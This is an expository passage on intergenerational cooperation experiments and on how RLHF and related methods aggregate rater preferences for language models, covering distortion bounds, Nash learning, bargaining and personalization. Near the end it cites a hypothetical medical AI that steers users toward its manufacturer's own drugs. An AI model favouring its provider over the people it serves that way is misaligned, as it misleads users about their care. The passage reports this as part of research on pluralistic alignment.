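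This breakdown is shaky because few freely extracted pools survived the first group. For all later groups, the simulations had to reuse the choices of only 10 people in the first case and 15 in the second. Participants' predictions about the rest of their group offer some further evidence. Among people who made the same prediction, voters chose about 3 units less than non-voters, which suggests that voting did more than reassure them about the others. However, participants earned nothing for accurate predictions.

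Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies. This is only a correlation, and Balmford and colleagues acknowledge that widespread democracy has not produced enough progress on climate change. They also cite an experiment in which elected representatives made cooperation worse, so the success of the median vote may not extend to other kinds of democracy.

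### Distrust among people alive at the same time

If most people in the first experiment were willing to hold back, the pools may have failed because people didn't trust the rest of their own group. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, a 2026 preprint by Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, compared generations of one person with generations of three. The pool held 60 units and refilled if a generation took no more than 30.

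When choosing for the first generation, 97.8% of people who decided alone took 30 or less. In groups of three, only 69.9% took their fair share of 10 or less. If members choose independently, all three would take 10 or less in only about a third of groups. Some groups with a member who took more than 10 still saved the pool, because other members took much less than their share. Bayle and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is conflict among contemporaries, and that people who care about the future may still take too much if they expect others to.

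*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021) reports a similar result. People took less from the pool if they had a material stake in its future, but this effect shrank or reversed after reminders that other people were present.

The one-person and three-person versions differ in more than the number of rivals, though. Someone who decides alone can keep 30 units without harming anybody, while a member of a trio can keep only 10. The person deciding alone also can't blame anyone else if the pool runs out. In both versions, participants made choices for several positions in the sequence before a random draw gave them one, which may have encouraged them to think about how later generations would fare.

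### A member who speaks for later groups

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) found much less restraint in an experiment where people did not compete to take more than their neighbours. Groups of three chose together between two options. For the first group, option A paid ¥3,600 and option B paid ¥2,700, which the members divided among themselves. Choosing A lowered both payments by ¥900 for every later group, while choosing B left them unchanged. A group that did not agree within ten minutes earned nothing from the task.

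In some chains of groups, one member of each group drew a card that told her to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Kamijo and colleagues call this person an *imaginary future generation*. Her pay came from her own group's share, so she earned nothing extra by negotiating well for later groups.

Groups without such a member chose B in 7 of 25 cases (28%), while groups with one chose it in 21 of 35 (60%). The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 6.00 and a p-value of 0.019.

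That test treats the 60 choices as independent, but each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. There were only 12 chains, five without a representative and seven with one. Recalculating from the published choices, with each chain as one observation, gives a two-sided permutation p-value of 0.049, which is weaker evidence than the original test suggests.

In the same data, the sixth and last group in each chain inherited the results of five earlier choices. The larger of its two payments averaged ¥360 in chains without a representative and ¥1,800 in chains with one. It would have been ¥3,600 without any damage.

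The representative also seems to have persuaded others. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other members in her groups favoured B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. The effect appeared mainly in groups where at least one member was not *prosocial*, meaning inclined to value other people's outcomes and equality, as measured by a separate questionnaire. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, compared with none of the 9 without one. When all three members were prosocial, the representative made no significant difference.

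Bayle and colleagues' explanation does not fit these results well. Nobody in this game could secretly take more than the others, yet most groups without a representative chose A. This may be because choosing A only reduced later payments, whereas overuse in the other games ruined every later group at once. Kamijo and colleagues also note that groups tend to act more selfishly than individuals.

They suspect their setting may have exaggerated the effect. The participants were Japanese students following professors' instructions, and may have felt strong pressure to play the role as expected. The students could also see members of later groups in the waiting room.

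### Future Design outside the laboratory

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who worked on the experiment, developed the idea into a wider programme called Future Design. *Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies* (Saijo, 2022) presents it as a way to create a society for future generations. Kamijo and colleagues describe a municipal version in which some residents speak for people in the future, others speak for people now, and the two sides negotiate a plan for their district.

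Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, report what they call the first attempt at deliberation in which some groups speak for future generations, in a Japanese municipality. Later Future Design papers cite it as finding that these groups produced more innovative plans than groups speaking for the present. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, review further work on municipal water systems, which found that imaginary future generations had markedly different visions for 2050. They also cite a large survey in which taking the perspective of future people made respondents more willing to accept higher water rates.

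This evidence shows that the role changes what residents propose, but they give up much less by proposing a plan than by carrying it out. A different plan is also not necessarily better for the people who will live with it.

Kuo and colleagues ran a randomized survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses. Half of the respondents answered five open questions about future generations and then took on the role of future people. These exercises raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. Everyone received the same small voucher whatever they chose, and nobody had to pay the tax.

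Other results are less encouraging. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017) tested a similar game in Bangladesh and found that an imaginary future generation had no effect on people in cities. Prosocial people were less common in cities than in the countryside, so this seems to conflict with the Japanese finding that the representative helps most where prosocial people are scarce. Kuo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the technique did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organizations.

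Some of the benefit may be possible without a representative. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021), people played a one-person version of the Japanese game. According to Kuo and colleagues, those who first imagined themselves in the next generation and made a request to the current one were 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,200 people, in which knowing that a choice would affect a future generation encouraged sustainable behaviour. However, the Japanese students in groups without a representative also knew that their choice would affect a future generation, and most of those groups still chose A.

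### What later groups could count on

These designs have different fallbacks for the people present, but none of them guarantees later groups much.

| Design | If the people present disagree | Least a later group could be left with |
|---|---|---|
| Free extraction | Each takes what they like | Nothing |
| Median vote | The median proposal binds everyone | Nothing |
| Partial vote | The median binds three people and two take what they like | Nothing |
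| Joint choice, with or without a representative | After ten minutes, all three earn nothing from the task | A choice between losing ¥900 and losing ¥1,800 |

The last row shows the losses the sixth group would face if all five earlier groups chose A, before counting the attendance fee. In the Bangladeshi version, people could use their initial endowment to avoid a negative payoff.

The ten-minute limit gave the Japanese representative some bargaining power, because she could in principle refuse to agree until everyone lost their pay. This makes the result less relevant to public offices that represent future generations but can only advise, not block a decision.

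### Whether the stand-in is right

The experiments tested whether present people hold back. In each game, later groups obviously wanted more money, so a representative didn't have to discover their preferences. Even so, 10 of the 33 representatives whose final opinion was clear favoured option A.

A resident who speaks for the people of 2050 has a harder task. She may have to decide whether they would prefer new water pipes or lower municipal debt, and two sincere representatives could disagree. She might persuade the town to save more but spend the savings on something later residents don't want. Such a mistake could harm them considerably, as it could have harmed the clinic's third doctor.

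The later participants were already alive when the earlier groups chose, and those choices did not determine who would be born. The games therefore measure generosity towards strangers who play later, which may be stronger or weaker than concern for people who don't exist yet.

Researchers could test a stand-in's accuracy on a small scale by asking one group to write down what it thinks the next group will want, then asking the next group what it wants. The choices would have to be ones on which people's tastes differ, because in a game where everyone wants more money, the stand-in could guess correctly without understanding anyone.

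## Language models trained on a sample of their users

Companies that train language models already have to guess what later users will want. They ask some people which answers they prefer, then use those judgments to train a model that will also serve people who were never asked.

Companies usually train language models on people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from.

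Someone who starts using the model later has no influence on any of these steps. The reward model also doesn't take into account which person made each comparison. It assumes that people pick answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. This formula, the Bradley-Terry model, treats all the comparisons as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

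### Pooled comparisons as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of the students who rate its answers have high-income parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

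Suppose 80% of the students are high-income, and the assistant can open with one of three topics. Students compare every pair of topics equally often and always pick the one they prefer.

| Topic | Utility, high-income | Utility, low-income | Average utility | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Deadlines | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0 |
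| Pell Grants | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 20% | −0.97 |

Pell Grants have the highest average utility but the lowest score. The scores rank the topics by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons that each topic wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens when people compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, each topic's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always predicts more wins, so a topic with more wins must have a higher score.

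The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they care. That is bad for the low-income students here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Such a rule would favor the fanatics in Cederborg's parliament.

The result also depends on which answers the raters compare. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If they also compare C, which nobody ranks first, A still wins 60% of its comparisons but B wins 70%, so the model learns to answer B. The three raters can make A win again by pretending to prefer C to B, because B then wins only 40% of its comparisons.

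Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting such disagreements by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset where some comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful answer to 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into helping with something dangerous. For one version of the new method, the figure was 32% when it ranked answers by their average score and 13% when it ranked them by the bottom of their range. The second ranking was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model.

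Ranking answers by the bottom of their utility range would also favour Pell Grants, because everyone gets at least 0.4 from them. But the method would first have to learn the utilities in the table, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility.

### What the missing information can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a method's *distortion*, which is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. In the college example, this ratio is 0.52/0.42, or 1.24, but it can be much higher for other populations.

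They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that raters are drawn at random from the users, and that each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that rater's own utilities. The number β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If someone picks their favourite answer over their least favourite 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. They also consider each prompt separately and let the number of comparisons grow without limit.

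Even then, if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. To see why, suppose 18.7% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority picks A almost every time, while the majority often picks it by mistake because they hardly care. As a result, every pair of answers splits the raters 50 to 50. Nothing in the data distinguishes A, although its average utility is 0.187 and that of every other answer is 0.081. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will rarely pick A.

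The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because how often someone picks A over B indicates how strongly they prefer it. Someone who picks A only 55% of the time probably doesn't care much. If everyone always picked their favourite, slight and strong preferences would produce the same choices.

The table gives the distortion of two methods when β is 4.6. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

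| Method | Model can change freely | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Above 2.34, at most 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |

An example shows why RLHF does worse when the model must stay close to the original. Suppose 4% of users get a utility of 1 from answer B and nothing from A or C. The other 96% get 1 from C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B. Nearly all comparisons of A or B are with C, and B wins 4.9% of these while A wins 4.6%. B therefore gets a higher score than A, although users would pick A about 70% of the time if they compared the two directly. If the original model almost never gives answer C, and training can't change it enough to start, training can only shift the model toward A or B. It shifts the model toward B, which gives users an average utility of 0.04, when A would give them 0.21.

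If the company also doesn't choose the answers in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited. Gölz and colleagues point out that this matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the top model could be much less useful to the average user than one further down.

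### Nash equilibrium is not Nash bargaining

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. Its name refers to Nash's theory of equilibrium, not his theory of bargaining. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose a lottery over answers. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers their answer, minus the probability that the user prefers the opponent's. The model is trained to play an equilibrium strategy, so no other permitted lottery would beat it on average. If there is no limit on how far training may move the model, this is the voting rule that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies as Fishburn's maximal lotteries.

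The two players are imaginary opponents, and the users are only judges. No user can refuse an outcome, there is no disagreement point, and users' gains are not multiplied together. In the three doctors' voting cycle, the method would choose each plan a third of the time. With the five raters, it picks A whether or not C is available.

In the college example, essay tips beat both other topics 80% of the time, so the method always opens with essay tips and the low-income students get 0.1, as they do under RLHF. The method's guarantee covers only the average over all users. Gölz and colleagues say that a high average is necessary but not sufficient when users differ, and leave fairness to later work.

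### Putting a fallback into training

Developers could instead train a language model toward a bargaining solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions as three ways to combine several objectives and a reference point into one objective. The reference point, or disagreement point, could be the model before training or no model at all.

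Suppose the company knows the utilities in the college example and can mix the topics in any proportion. The original model opens with each topic a third of the time, which gives high-income students a utility of 0.45 and low-income students a utility of 0.43.

| Objective | How often it opens with Pell Grants | High-income utility | Low-income utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or Nash learning | 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
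| Highest average utility | 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Nash product over the two groups, fallback is the original model | 44% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Nash product over the two groups, fallback is no answer, worth 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Highest utility for the worse-off group | 40% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If the product has one factor per student instead of one per group, the third and fourth rows change to 40% and 91%, because most of the factors are then for high-income students.

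Using the original model as the fallback ensures that training leaves neither group worse off, but it also preserves any bias in the original model. If that model always opened with essay tips, the high-income students would already have their favourite. Any change would make them worse off than under the fallback, so the low-income students would stay at 0.1.

Researchers have used Nash bargaining in training, but mostly with tasks or objectives as the bargainers. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method by Navon and colleagues that treats each small change to a model as a bargain between tasks, with no change as the disagreement point. The Nash solution is a weighted sum of the changes that would help each task most. Each task's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so a task that gains little counts for more. *Uncovering Cross-Objective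 Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version of this calculation for language models with several reward functions.

If each group of users had its own reward function, the groups could replace the tasks. The fallback at each step would then be the model produced by the previous step, so a group would keep its earlier gains. This protection holds only if the steps are small and the estimates are accurate, and it doesn't cover a group without a reward function.

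*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead takes as its disagreement point a model at which the objectives are in competitive equilibrium. It then maximizes the product of the objectives' improvements over that model. This resembles Diffractor's kinder fallback, in which both players do what is best for themselves if bargaining fails.

Other methods focus on the worst-off group. Gölz and colleagues cite work that sorts users into clusters with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each, and maximizes the lowest reward. This amounts to the egalitarian solution with a disagreement point of zero. However, users' comparisons determine only the differences between rewards within each cluster. Adding 10 to every reward in one cluster fits the data equally well and can change which cluster appears worst off. A company could make the original model the disagreement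 point by setting its average reward to zero in every cluster, but it would still have to assume that one point of reward means the same in each cluster.

Gupta and colleagues' direction-based bargaining method avoids that assumption. They prove that no method that knows only these directions can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every standard bargaining problem, so theirs aims for a different solution. In their experiments, it also worked when they estimated the directions from comparisons, the kind of data companies collect. But they tested it on arranging agents in formation and dividing a stock portfolio, and left large-scale learning to future work. The kind of efficiency they prove doesn't by itself ensure that each participant does at least as well as under the original model.

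In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a language model learns by negotiating with a copy of itself. The two have personas with conflicting aims, and a judge decides whether they have agreed on a concrete solution. The researchers prepared the list of personas in advance, so a future user's preferences are represented only if one of the personas resembles her.

### What a sample can guarantee to everyone else

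Getting everyone to agree directly would take a great deal of communication. Nayebi (2026) proves in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that for N participants to agree approximately about M objectives, they may have to exchange an amount of information at least proportional to M × N². Doubling the number of participants can therefore quadruple the amount.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, studies how well a sample can stand in for everybody. Each item in the sample is one random person's answer to one random question. If the questions have two possible answers, a model's score is the share of people's judgments that it matches, averaged over the questions. Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score in the sample is within ε of the score in the whole population for every model the company could choose, provided that the sample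 contains at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

items. Here c is a constant and V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the available models are. It is the largest number of questions for which they could produce every possible combination of answers.

The number of items needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. For example, 738 random items are enough to estimate the score of one model chosen in advance to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. More items are needed if the company also uses the sample to choose the model, because a flexible enough model could match every recorded judgment and still do badly on judgments outside the sample.

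If the sample is large enough, the model that scores highest in the sample has a population score within 2ε of the best possible. This guarantee is about the average, so a model that matches 90% of all judgments could still get every question wrong for a tenth of the users. Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem for samples. If there are three or more possible answers and the model can rank them in any order, no procedure based on a sample can both satisfy counterparts of Arrow's conditions and settle on a definite answer whenever the population isn't evenly split.

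The bound requires independent draws from the same population and mix of questions that the model will later face. If Carol is effectively another random draw from that population, it doesn't matter that nobody asked her. But suppose a million comparisons show that 70% of current users prefer short answers. Later, half the users are newcomers, and only 20% of them prefer short answers. The overall share is then 45%, so a model that gives short answers no longer suits most people. Another million comparisons from the original population would only make the company more confident in the outdated 70% figure.

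The company can survey users again and retrain the model, which is easier than taking back computing time that earlier arrivals already hold. But those users will have been using the old model, which may have changed what they want. Suppose 55% of people initially prefer short answers. After a year with a model that gives short answers, 75% prefer them, but a year with a model that gives long answers would have led 75% to prefer long ones. Whichever model the company releases, the next survey will seem to confirm its choice. Even an accurate survey can't determine which of the two populations the company should have created. The same problem arose with policies that determine who is born.

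### The objection to aggregating preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to combine. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences don't capture everything people value. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues urge caution for a more practical reason, because a recorded choice can depend on the day of the week, a mistake, or how the rater understood the instructions. In their jailbreak experiment, the reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, while the one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%. The difference came from the question raters answered, so it would be misleading to treat either set of choices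 as simply what people want.

A standard can also protect people who weren't in the sample. A good college adviser tells students about financial aid if they might need it, even if most students find the subject boring. That duty applies to next year's students as much as to this year's. But someone has to write the standard. If the people affected negotiate it, they bargain over the standard instead of individual answers, and they still need a rule for settling disagreements and someone to speak for those who aren't there.

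### Giving different people different answers

Many conflicts in the college example would disappear if the assistant knew each student's income. It could open with essay tips for high-income students and Pell Grants for the others. This would give an average utility of 0.60, compared with at most 0.52 if it used the same mixture of topics for every student.

Chat services with user accounts already store custom instructions, settings and memories of earlier conversations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use such information to extend the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list at once. This is difficult because groups overlap. A user might be a nurse, a parent and a beginner, but she can receive only one distribution of answers. Training a separate model for each combination of ten groups could require 1,024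 models and would leave very little data for each. The paper's method instead trains a single policy that combines what it has learned about each of a user's groups.

Under the same assumptions as before, each group's distortion approaches 2.34 or less when β is 4.6. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to always give it, the distortion approaches 1, so the group loses almost nothing. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

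The method requires a list of groups before training begins and a way to determine which of them a user belongs to. The raters also have to come from the population that will use the model. Reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total. A future user whose group isn't on the list is covered only through broader groups, such as the group of all users, where her preferences may count for very little.

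Personalization also doesn't settle conflicts over shared outcomes. Two doctors can each have an assistant with the style they prefer, but they still have to divide the clinic's computing time. And if Alice wants help hurting Bob, an assistant that adapts to her makes Bob worse off.

Companies may also have their own reasons not to serve their users well. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, give the example of a drug manufacturer whose medical AI recommends the manufacturer's own products. They study a market in which several such providers choose how their models will behave, and each user then picks a provider. If the providers can personalize their models, every user does almost as well as she would with a provider that fully shared her aims but had only the information that all the providers share. This requires the providers'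 interests to differ so that, for each user, some positive combination of them roughly matches her own.

If each provider must offer the same anonymous model to everyone, all users can end up with nearly useless advice under the same condition. A provider may withhold information from everyone to stop a few users from acting on it in ways the provider dislikes.

Collina and colleagues also consider the arrival of a new user whose preferences could be anything. Existing users keep their guarantees if the models are personalized, but can lose them if the models are anonymous. The result gives the new user no guarantee in either case, because her preferences may not match any combination of the providers' interests.
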